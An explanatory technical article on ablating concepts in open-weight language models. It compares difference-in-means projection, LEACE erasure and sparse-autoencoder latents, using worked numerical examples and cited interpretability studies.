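# Training sparse autoencoders to ablate concepts in open-weight language models

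## Concepts, directions and ablation in a language model

Concept ablation suppresses one thing that a language model represents, such as French text, grammatical gender or a topic in biology, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Researchers use it to find out what a representation does, by observing how the output changes without it, and to alter what a model writes without retraining it. Ablation changes the numbers the network computes between prompt and reply, so it requires an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company that serves its model over the internet normally returns only text, which gives outsiders no way to read or overwrite those numbers.

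There are two usual ways to find a concept in a language model before suppressing it. One is to collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, average the model's internal state over each group, and subtract one average from the other. This takes almost no compute. The other is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the model's internal states into many small parts, and then look for the part that matches the concept. People disagree about whether a clean ablation requires this extra training.

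### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, that vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of this process that most later work uses. Each layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. The residual stream is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. An activation here means the residual stream at one layer for one token.

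The stream has a fixed size in any given model. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) worked with GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose streams hold 768, 2,304 and 4,096 numbers respectively.

What a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an edit at one layer reaches all the layers after it. Later layers can also add the concept back, which is why many ablations repeat the edit at every layer. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. If the whole space were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent a concept such as French. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language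 Models*, checked this on small models and found the coordinates no easier to interpret than random directions.

A token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give the example of two sentences that begin "The bar", one about closing time and the other about metal. The activation for "bar" is the same in both. Because a concept may show up in the activations only partway through a text, ablations usually act on all tokens.

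### Concepts as directions

Both ways of finding a concept rest on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation reaches along the direction, the more of the concept the text has. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write an activation x as a sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

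where each a is a fixed direction for one concept and each z is the strength of that concept in the text at hand. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one text. Their example is a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon: tennis is present, and so are the two players, a championship match, England and a lopsided result, but hardly anything else out of an enormous stock of concepts.

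Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are directions) from a weak form (some are). The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformers lay out in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, including for gender, English-to-French translation, sentiment and political slant, but Lee and colleagues point out that evidence for one concept, layer or model does not carry over to the next. They describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes (simple classifiers that read an activation along one direction) distinguished black stones from white only 62 to 75% of the time. When the probes classified them as "my stone" or "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%. The same model therefore had a clean direction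 for one description of the concept but not for the other. Anyone who sets out to ablate a concept assumes that the weak form holds for that concept, as they have described it, at the layer they have picked.

There are also far more concepts than dimensions. At most 2,304 directions can be mutually perpendicular in 2,304 dimensions, so if a model stores more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles, but when they were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

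In the pentagon, neighbouring arrows stand 72 degrees apart, so an activation that contains only concept A, at strength 1, also has a component of 0.31 along each neighbour and of −0.81 along each of the two far arrows. Reading any of those four concepts along its own arrow therefore gives a false signal, which the toy-model paper calls interference. A nonlinear step can remove it by discarding negative values and subtracting a small offset from the rest, with some loss of accuracy. This works as long as few concepts are active together, which is why sparsity makes the packing worthwhile. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k concepts are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m concepts and read each one linearly to within a small error. For a fixed k, capacity therefore grows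 exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the direction along which a model writes a concept from the direction along which the concept is best read. In their two-dimensional example, the "cat" and "happy" directions are not perpendicular, but reading "cat" along a line perpendicular to "happy", and "happy" along a line perpendicular to "cat", recovers both concepts perfectly. A difference-in-means ablation uses one direction for both reading and writing, while most SAEs have separate weights for each.

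### Ablating a difference-in-means direction

The two groups of example texts make up a contrast set. Let μ₊ be the mean activation on the examples with the concept and μ₋ the mean on those without. The difference-in-means direction is

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

where the division scales the vector to length one. The contrast set can be small. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models towards them, used 144 labelled examples per concept, half of them positive.

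To ablate the direction, one subtracts from each activation its component along v:

x' = x − (v·x)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1), then v·x = 2.6 and x' = x − 2.6v = (1.44, −1.08). The component along v is now zero, and the rest of x is unchanged. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this ablation at every layer, so that later computations receive no signal along v. Some researchers instead set the component to its average on neutral text, because zero may be an unusual value.

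EleutherAI, a research group, proved that neutralising this single direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a yes-or-no concept. To see why it is sufficient, write δ for the raw difference μ₊ − μ₋. A linear predictor gives an activation the score β·x + α, so its average score on the positive examples minus its average on the negative ones is β·δ. EleutherAI proved that, for the usual loss functions, a predictor with β·δ at or below zero does no better than a constant guess. Projecting out v makes the two means equal, so δ is zero. Then β·δ is zero for every β, and no linear predictor does better than a constant guess.

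The proof applies only to linear readers, one layer, and text like that in the contrast set. A nonlinear reader might still recover the concept. The theorem also doesn't limit what other information is removed along v. If the two groups of texts differ in more than the intended concept, v will include those other differences too. Least-squares concept erasure refines the method by rescaling the space by the covariance of the data before projecting. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes this as the optimal way to remove a property from a distribution of activations, and uses the plain projection to edit a single vector.

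### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns its directions from unlabelled activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of strengths z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The matrix W_enc and the two b vectors are learned weights. Each entry of z is a latent, each d is the decoder direction of its latent, and the set of decoder directions is the dictionary. The SAE's width is its number of latents, which is usually several times the size of the activation. For Gemma-2-2B, Liu and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers.

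The function σ keeps most latents at zero. A ReLU zeroes negative values, a JumpReLU zeroes everything below a threshold learned for each latent, and a TopK function keeps only the k largest values. The average number of latents active on a token is the SAE's L0. In those Gemma SAEs, L0 ranges from 59 to 141, depending on the layer.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

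The training loss has two parts. One measures how much of the activation the SAE fails to reconstruct, the other penalises using many latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Cunningham and colleagues penalised the sum of the latents' strengths, while Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs trained with a penalty on the number of active latents. With a TopK function, the penalty is unnecessary because k already fixes that number.

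Peng and colleagues use an analogy with vocabulary to explain why this should produce latents that match concepts. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, and must describe each scene in very few words, might coin a single word for the pair. When they first see a tree on its own, they need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk", and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have served them better. The hope is that varied data and a limit on words per description push towards separate words for separate things, but training can go wrong in ways that interfere with this.

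Latents are numbered but have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each responds to, typically by showing another language model the passages on which the latent is most active and asking for a description. Cunningham and colleagues then scored each description by how well it predicted the latent's strength on other text. Among the first five latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, a very small model, "words beginning with w" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that the last description was useless for predicting the latent's strength.

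### Ablating and clamping a latent

Suppose latent j is the one that matches the concept. Ablating it takes four steps, at each token:

1. Encode the activation x to get the strengths z.
2. Decode z unchanged to get x̂, and keep the part the SAE failed to rebuild, e = x − x̂. This is the reconstruction error.
3. Set z_j to zero, leave every other latent alone, and decode again. The result is x̂ − z_j d_j.
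4. Add e back and pass the sum to the rest of the model.

Written out, the sum is

x' = (x̂ − z_j d_j) + (x − x̂) = x − z_j d_j

so the whole procedure amounts to subtracting the latent's strength times its decoder direction from the original activation. Liu and colleagues skip the detour and subtract directly, summing over all the latents they want to remove.

Putting the error back matters because SAE reconstructions lose a lot of information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40, with no concept ablated. Without step 4, that damage would be mistaken for an effect of the ablation. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the error out of both runs and compares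 the ablated reconstruction with the intact one. This isolates the latent's effect, but in a model the SAE has already degraded.

The formula resembles the projection, with z_j in place of v·x, but it changes nothing on a token where the latent is off, because z_j is zero there. The projection alters every activation that has any component along v. The subtraction can also leave a nonzero component along the decoder direction. For example, if x = (3, 1) again, the decoder direction is the same (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder gives a strength of 2, then x' = (1.8, −0.6), which still has a component of 0.6 along that direction. If that remainder belongs to other concepts that overlap with this one, it should stay. If it is there because the encoder underestimates the concept's strength, some of the concept is still in the model.

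Clamping forces the latent to a chosen value α:

x' = x + (α − z_j)d_j

Ablation is the case α = 0. With any other value, the edit also changes tokens where the latent was off, because it adds α d_j there. A negative α sets the latent below zero, which a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder never does. This is less precise than ablation, and people use it when setting the latent to zero has too little effect.

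### What makes an ablation clean

A clean ablation removes the target concept and changes nothing else that anyone measures. That comes to three tests.

A successful ablation removes the concept from the model. One can check for this in the output (does the model still write French?) or in the activations (can a probe still find French in them?), and the two checks may give different results. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* distinguishes information a model represents from information it uses, since a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the output. An ablation that stops the behaviour while a probe still finds the concept passes the output check but fails the activation check.

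An ablation must leave other concepts intact, especially closely related ones. RAVEL, a test set that Hoang and colleagues use, tests for this kind of selectivity with facts about cities. The experimenter swaps the part of the activation that carries the country, so that the model places Paris in Japan, and then checks whether the model's answers about the city's language and continent are unchanged. Experimenters can use the same check for an ablation.

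An ablation must preserve the model's fluency and general ability. Wu and colleagues use a language model to grade each steered answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, so a low grade on any one of them greatly lowers the overall score. For an ablation, the concept grade would be reversed, so that an answer without the concept would score highest.

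All three tests need a control, because any edit disturbs a model somewhat. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction changed 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data, though the behaviour under study survived. A random direction is a weak control, however, because in a space of many hundreds of dimensions or more it is nearly perpendicular to everything of interest and removes almost nothing. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, projecting out a concept's direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept at a median of 2,552 times the rate of random directions. That comparison also leaves out the cases where ablating the concept's direction failed to reduce separation.

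The study by Liu and colleagues shows that the tests can give different results. They ablated 2,529 latents in Gemma-2-2B whose strength rises with how story-like a text is. Ratings of agency in the generated text (whether somebody is doing something, on a scale of 1 to 5) fell by 1.86 points, compared with 0.36 when they ablated the same number of random latents. Accuracy at picking the right ending for an English story fell by 9.1 percentage points more than under random ablation, while accuracy on elementary science questions, an unrelated ability, held up better than under random ablation. Ablation was less selective among neighbouring concepts. Ablating only the latents most closely tied to agency lowered the rating for sequence of events by 1.96, more than the 1.55 from ablating the event latents.

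### The claim and its rival

The claim under examination is that clean ablation requires an SAE trained on the target model. Its defenders argue from superposition that if concepts overlap in activation space and no contrast set perfectly isolates one of them, only a dictionary learned from a broad range of text can give that concept its own direction. They add that the dictionary must come from the target model because it describes that model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues made an early version of this argument. Their latents identified what was responsible for a behaviour more finely than earlier decompositions had, and they hoped the method would make targeted editing possible.

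The rival claim is that a difference between two means works as well as an SAE. EleutherAI's theorem supports this claim in theory, and *AXBENCH* is its best-known experimental support. *AXBENCH* found that SAEs did worse than difference-in-means at both detecting concepts and steering, but its steering experiments added concepts to a model's output and did not remove any. Jørgensen and Hansen also argue that SAEs do far better on the same benchmark when the experimenter uses labelled data to choose the latents. If so, the SAE method would need labelled examples too.

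## Why a difference-based direction can mix concepts, and what a sparse dictionary adds

The argument for SAEs starts from what a difference between two means contains. If an activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by its strength, then the mean activation over a group of texts is the same sum with average strengths. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

μ₊ − μ₋ = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + … + Δ_M a_M

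where Δ_i is the average strength of concept i in the texts with the target, minus its average strength in the texts without it. Concepts that are equally strong in both groups cancel. All the others stay in the vector, weighted by their Δ, whether or not the experimenter thought of them.

Someone who wants a direction for French, and compares French novels with English news reports, gets a direction that also captures fiction, dialogue and whatever else separates novels from news. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as typical contaminants. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a severe case from image models. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, beards and neckties appear almost only on men. The directions that researchers trained for the two concepts nearly coincided, and steering an image generator towards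 neckties also produced moustaches.

### A worked example

In a two-dimensional example, the target lies along the first axis and one confounder (a concept that tends to accompany the target) lies along the second. The target is on average 4 units stronger in the positive texts than in the negative ones. The confounder has strength 5 wherever it occurs, and it occurs in 80% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones, so its mean difference is (0.8 − 0.2) × 5 = 3. The difference vector is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

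An activation that contains only the target, (5, 0), has a component of 4 along v, so ablating v gives (5, 0) − 4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, −2.4). This leaves 36% of the target and pushes the confounder to a negative strength that no text would produce. An activation that contains only the confounder, (0, 5), has a component of 3 along v and becomes (−2.4, 3.2), so the edit removes over a third of the confounder even though the target was absent.

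The two group means in the contrast set differ by exactly (4, 3). The projection removes this difference, so the means coincide, as EleutherAI's theorem requires, and the averages would not show the failure. It appears only on texts that contain just one of the target and the confounder.

An SAE latent with direction (1, 0) that is active only when the target is present has strength 5 on the first activation and 0 on the second. Subtracting its contribution gives (0, 0) and (0, 5), which removes the target from the first activation and leaves the second unchanged.

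### The purer direction and the gate

That latent differs from v in two ways. Its direction contains no confounder, and it also works as a gate, because the edit does nothing on tokens where the latent is off. Arguments for SAEs often run these together, but one can have either without the other:

| Edit | Target only, (5, 0) | Confounder only, (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Project out v | (1.8, −2.4) | (−2.4, 3.2) |
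| Subtract the component along v, but only where the target is present | (1.8, −2.4) | (0, 5) |
| Project out the pure direction (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Subtract the SAE latent | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |

When concept directions are perpendicular, ablating the pure direction gives the full benefit without a gate. Using a gate without the pure direction protects text that never contained the target concept, but doesn't improve removal of the target.

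A gate doesn't require an SAE either, since a classifier with a threshold would be enough. EleutherAI worked out the erasing edit for the case where every text's label is known. It shifts each activation along the difference vector by an amount that depends only on the label. With groups of equal size, it subtracts half the vector from every positive example and adds half to every negative one. However, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *MidSteer* that a plain projection can be built into the model's weight matrices, after which it adds no computation. A gated edit is nonlinear, so each token has to be checked while the model runs.

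### When the directions overlap

Superposition means that concept directions are usually not perpendicular. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the usual consequence, which is that when two features overlap, moving an activation along the direction of one also changes the other. If the two directions in the example have an overlap (cosine) of 0.3, the target stays at (1, 0) and the confounder moves to (0.3, 0.954). With the same mean differences of 4 and 3, the difference vector is (4.9, 2.86) and v is about (0.86, 0.50).

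The table lists each result as a pair of strengths, target first and confounder second, so (0, 5) again means no target and an intact confounder. It also includes an activation that contains both concepts.

| Edit | Target only, (5, 0) | Confounder only, (0, 5) | Both, (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out v | (1.96, −2.28) | (−2.61, 3.04) | (−0.65, 0.76) |
| Project out the target's own direction | (0, 0) | (−1.5, 5) | (−1.5, 5) |
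| Latent that reads along the target's direction, with a threshold of 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (−1.5, 5) |
| Latent that reads along a line perpendicular to the confounder | (0, 0) | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

Here a perfectly pure direction is no longer enough, because the confounder at strength 5 has a component of 1.5 along the target's direction, and the projection removes it. A threshold prevents this when the confounder appears alone, because a score of 1.5 leaves the latent off. When both concepts are present, the score is 6.5, so the latent switches on and the edit removes 1.5 too much.

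Only the edit in the last row gets every case right, because it reads along one direction and writes along another, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "cat" and "happy". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) similarly distinguishes, for classifiers, the concept's own direction from the direction that best separates the two classes. The two can differ when another feature is correlated with the concept or overlaps it. The edit is linear and needs no gate, so anyone who knew the two directions could construct it without training an SAE.

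The gate becomes useful again when there are many concepts. No reading direction can then be perpendicular to the directions of all the other concepts, so small false signals remain, and the gate's threshold sets them to zero.

### Interference that the angles do not reveal

An overlap of 0.3 does no harm between two concepts that never occur together in the same token's activation, at least for an edit with a good gate. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turn this into a measure. For two latents i and j of an SAE, they define the effective interference as

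I_ij = ρ_ij × π_ij × M_ij

where ρ is the cosine between the two decoder directions, π is the fraction of tokens on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their strengths on those tokens. Suppose M is 25. A pair with cosine 0.3 that is active together on one token in a thousand has an interference of 0.0075. A pair with cosine 0.05 that is active together on half of all tokens has 0.625, about eighty times as much, though a list of angles would have flagged the other pair.

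In four kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 latents and trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, the overall overlap between decoder directions rose during training, while effective interference fell from its peak. When an SAE had to read and write along the same direction, without a bias term, training pushed apart mainly the latents that were often active together.

A bias in the encoder can correct for false signals only on average. Suppose the target's true strength is 5 and the confounder accompanies it half the time, also at strength 5. The mean false signal is then 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75, and a bias of −0.75 makes the target read as 4.25 when it is alone and 5.75 when the confounder is present. Letting the encoder's directions differ from the decoder's works better. In Costa and Tolooshams' SAEs that allowed this, a latent's encoder direction barely responded to the decoder directions of other latents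 that were often active at the same time, so training had moved towards the last row of the table above.

However, the same SAEs kept the decoder directions of such pairs positively aligned, and cross-terms between latents (counting positive and negative ones together) were roughly 40 to 50% of the size of the reconstruction. After an edit subtracts one latent, its neighbours still contribute along its direction, so a probe used to check the ablation will detect their contributions if it reads along that direction. Effective interference describes the latents an SAE has learned, which may not be the model's own concepts, and Costa and Tolooshams do not claim that it predicts changes in the model's behaviour.

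### Balancing the contrast set

The simplest way to fix the problem in the worked example is to choose better texts. If the confounder occurs in half of the positive texts and half of the negative ones, its mean difference is zero, the difference vector is (4, 0), and v is the pure target direction. This provides the full first advantage claimed for an SAE, but requires some care in collecting examples. For the French case, it means comparing French novels with English novels or, better, the same passages in French and English.

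Balancing requires knowing what to balance, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* warns that hidden imbalances can remain even in a deliberately balanced set. It also requires examples in which one concept appears without the other, and CelebA, for instance, has few images of women in neckties. When the concepts' directions overlap, balancing gives the right direction to write along, but the projection also reads along that direction and so picks up part of the other concept. The result is the edit in the second row of the overlap table.

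Small contrast sets add another error, unrelated to confounders, because any two finite groups of texts differ by chance in every irrelevant concept. With 72 texts in each group, one activation per text and 2,304 dimensions that vary equally, the chance part of the difference vector has a length of about √(2304 × 2/72) = 8 times the standard deviation along one dimension. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the true figure is lower, but chance differences could still easily hide a weak concept. More texts would fix this, but Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used an SAE instead. They amplified the latents that best separate the two groups before taking the difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the resulting vectors succeeded more often for all six concepts they tried. However,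 they were adding concepts rather than ablating them, and the method works only for models that already have an SAE.

Projecting the vector onto a suitable subspace is another way to purify it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures the target's displacement from the average of many class means, so the result doesn't depend on a single comparison group. It then projects this displacement onto the directions in which the target varies and the other classes do not. The method needs a dataset with many labelled classes, but it doesn't need a dictionary.

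EleutherAI argues instead that some mixing is an advantage. An experimenter's labels may be noisy, or the model may use a concept that is only correlated with the labelled one. Suppose the model reads its own concept along some unknown direction β, and this reading predicts the labels better than a constant guess. By the earlier theorem, β then has a positive component along the difference vector, so pushing an activation along that vector always moves the model's reading in the right direction. No other direction guarantees this. In the worked example, let β be (−0.1, 1), so that the model relies almost entirely on the confounder. A push of one unit along the pure target direction changes the reading by −0.1, which is the wrong direction, while the same push along v changes it by +0.52.

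The result applies to adding a vector, and it guarantees the sign of the change but doesn't rule out side effects. It still suits someone who wants to remove a behaviour and isn't sure which concept drives it. It is less helpful to an experimenter who needs a clean ablation, because a direction that covers several concepts also damages neighbouring ones.

### LEACE: a guarantee, given labels

*LEACE* (2023), which introduces least-squares concept erasure, extends the result on yes-or-no concepts to any number of labelled classes. It shows that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

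If every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, for much the same reason as in the yes-or-no case. The predictor's average output is the same for every class, and under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the average loss. Conversely, if a constant guess is the best available under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, then no small change to the predictor's weights can lower the loss. This implies that each class mean equals the overall mean.

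Many edits make the means equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance. It rescales the space so that the data vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that are correlated with the labels, and undoes the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, with δ for the raw difference of means, Σ for the covariance of the activations and μ for their overall mean, this comes to

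x' = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

LEACE therefore reads along Σ⁻¹δ and writes along δ. This provides the separate reading direction needed in the overlap example, and LEACE computes it from a covariance matrix without training. Gaintseva and colleagues proved that the plain projection is equivalent to LEACE when the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, but real activations meet neither condition.

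In the worked example with perpendicular concepts, the confounder's variance within each group is 25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4. If the target's within-group variance is 1, the two concepts are independent within each group, and the origin is the overall mean, LEACE turns (5, 0) into about (0.6, −3.3) and (0, 5) into about (−0.8, 4.4). It leaves 12% of the target, compared with 36% for the projection, and damages the confounder-only activation much less. But it still subtracts along (4, 3), which adds a large negative confounder component to text that had none, so LEACE does not replace a balanced contrast set.

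On language models, the covariance correction makes a large difference. *LEACE* reports an experiment that erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer, fitting each layer's eraser only after editing the layers before it, because each edit changes the input to later layers. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A version without the correction for correlated features, which for a yes-or-no concept amounts to the plain projection, raised the error to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Part of speech is a very broad concept, so some of the damage under LEACE presumably comes from losing the concept itself. Even with the correction, Pythia 12B did worse than the frequency-only predictor, at 3.20 against 2.66, which the theorems about equal means do not rule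 out.

### What LEACE leaves behind, and what it takes along

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose texts with the concept lie at +3 or −3 along some direction, equally often, and texts without it lie at 0. Both groups have a mean of 0, so no linear predictor can tell them apart, but squaring the coordinate separates them perfectly. A language model has many nonlinear steps that might do something similar.

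Extending the guarantee has proved difficult. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) derives an eraser that gives all classes equal covariances as well as equal means, and tests it on labelled image datasets. Some modern image networks trained on the erased data learned slowly for about 16 epochs, then reached a lower loss than networks trained on the original images. Because the eraser had to treat each class differently, it left information about the class in higher-order statistics, which the networks learned to use. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all the quadratic methods they tried.

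Damage to correlated concepts is a problem for linear readers too. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some of this damage is unavoidable. In their example, 88% of chest X-rays with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A linear score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for healthy ones, with or without a tube, would average 0.88 over the tube images and 0.11 over the rest. Erasing the tube concept requires every linear score to have the same average in both groups, so no such score can exist afterward. The erasure either destroys the linear signal for collapsed lungs or leaves a signal that carries information about tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

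The proof splits the covariance between activations and labels into a part found among examples with the same diagnosis and a part that arises because both vary with the diagnosis. This is the same decomposition as for the difference vector, with the diagnosis as the confounder. The second part disappears if tubes are equally common in both diagnoses, so a balanced set avoids the forced trade-off. Without one, He and colleagues erase only the first part, which requires labels for both concepts and deliberately leaves the overall correlation in place. They worked with image embeddings, but the theorem applies to any vectors.

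A test on short biographies shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. *LEACE* reports erasing gender from the biographies' representations in BERT, an older language model, and then predicting each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158.

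LEACE also needs labels, whereas training an SAE does not. Sometimes clustering, which takes much less compute than training an SAE, can supply them. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) clustered document embeddings and used the clusters as class labels to erase language or source. On two collections of Swiss legal texts in three languages, this matched LEACE with true labels, both in how well a linear probe could still recover the language and in how well search worked afterwards. It worked less well on US Supreme Court documents from three sources, where the probe still scored 0.70 with cluster labels, against 0.62 with true labels (0.5 is chance). Clustering finds a concept that largely determines which embeddings lie close together, as language does. A narrow topic in biology would not form its own cluster, so an SAE's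 large dictionary is more likely to isolate it. Kiepura and colleagues also found that, in some settings, nonlinear probes still recovered much of what linear probes no longer could.

### When an SAE finds the true directions

The worked examples assumed that the SAE had a latent pointing exactly at the target. Training may not produce one, and the theory is much less favourable to the SAE than the examples are.

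Even when the true directions are known, an activation may have more than one sparse description. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a unique one. It uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions with m or fewer active concepts, because subtracting one from the other would produce a dependent set of at most 2m directions. In the toy-model paper's pentagon, any three arrows are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only one active concept at a time. Adding dimensions can raise the spark, but not if three or more concepts stay in the same plane. For example, if a dictionary represents the seven days of the week as directions on a circle, its spark is 3 however many dimensions the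 space has.

The SAE must also learn the directions and compute the strengths in a single simple step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual encoder, which is almost linear, is too weak to reach the solutions the classical theory covers. The paper adds that it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries SAEs learn satisfy such conditions.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact solution for a simplified SAE that has no bias and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. In one example, three concepts point 120 degrees apart in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The optimal SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Ablating the second concept's latent would change nothing, because that latent is already off. The concept's contribution sits partly in the reconstruction error, which the ablation procedure adds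 back. Cui and colleagues proved that recovery becomes perfect when concepts are so rare that hardly any activation contains two at once, provided no two directions overlap positively. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs described earlier, with dozens of latents active on a typical token, are very far from that condition, though real SAEs also have biases and separate encoder directions to help them.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, asks which sets of latents could be an optimum of the training loss, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The analysis assumes that the encoder is as good as it could be. Two latents can stay separate if each still covers its full range, from absent to strong, while the other is off. Independent, sparse concepts easily meet this condition. If two concepts are never both absent and their directions are closely aligned, training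 can lower the loss by merging them. A latent that is active only while another latent is active is never optimal. An optimal dictionary therefore can't have one latent for French and another for French legal language that is on only when the French latent is on. This explains why specific latents absorb general ones in trained SAEs.

Dorrell's condition is a fair way to judge what an SAE adds over a balanced contrast set. Both need texts in which the target or the confounder appears without the other. To balance a contrast set, someone has to know about the confounder and make it equally common on both sides. For an SAE, it is enough that the various combinations occur somewhere in the training text, so nobody has to identify the confounder. This is an advantage on a large and varied corpus, but it shrinks when the SAE is applied to unfamiliar text. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfied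 his conditions on the dataset they were trained on, and increasingly failed them as the test data became less similar to it.

Training can fail to reach an optimum even when the conditions for it are met. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on synthetic data with known directions, some of them nested, as French legal language is within French. He varied the degree of nesting, the sparsity penalty and the width over 165 combinations, and one series included 3,300 training runs. No run recovered the full dictionary, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The learned latents typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true direction, and many more latents were active than there were concepts present.

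Ablating a direction with cosine c to the target leaves 1 − c² of the target, so cosines of 0.5 to 0.7 leave 75% to 51%. The contaminated difference vector in the worked example had a cosine of 0.8 and left 36%. SAEs have difficulty with nested concepts, and a dictionary may split one concept across several latents, though an experimenter could ablate those together. The SAE did better in the example because its latent was assumed to have a cosine of 1 with the target, and low reconstruction error is not evidence that a trained SAE has such a latent.

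## How a sparse autoencoder is trained for one model, and what goes wrong

Training an SAE involves many more choices than computing a difference-in-means direction, which only requires choosing two groups of texts and a layer. Several of these choices determine whether the target concept gets its own latent. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) documents the training choices for an SAE suite that Google released for its open-weight Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

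### From text to activations

An SAE is trained on the activations at one place in one model, so the first step is to choose that place. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately), and the residual stream after both. They trained a wider range of SAEs at four layers than at the rest, roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, these are layers 16, 31, 40 and 53.

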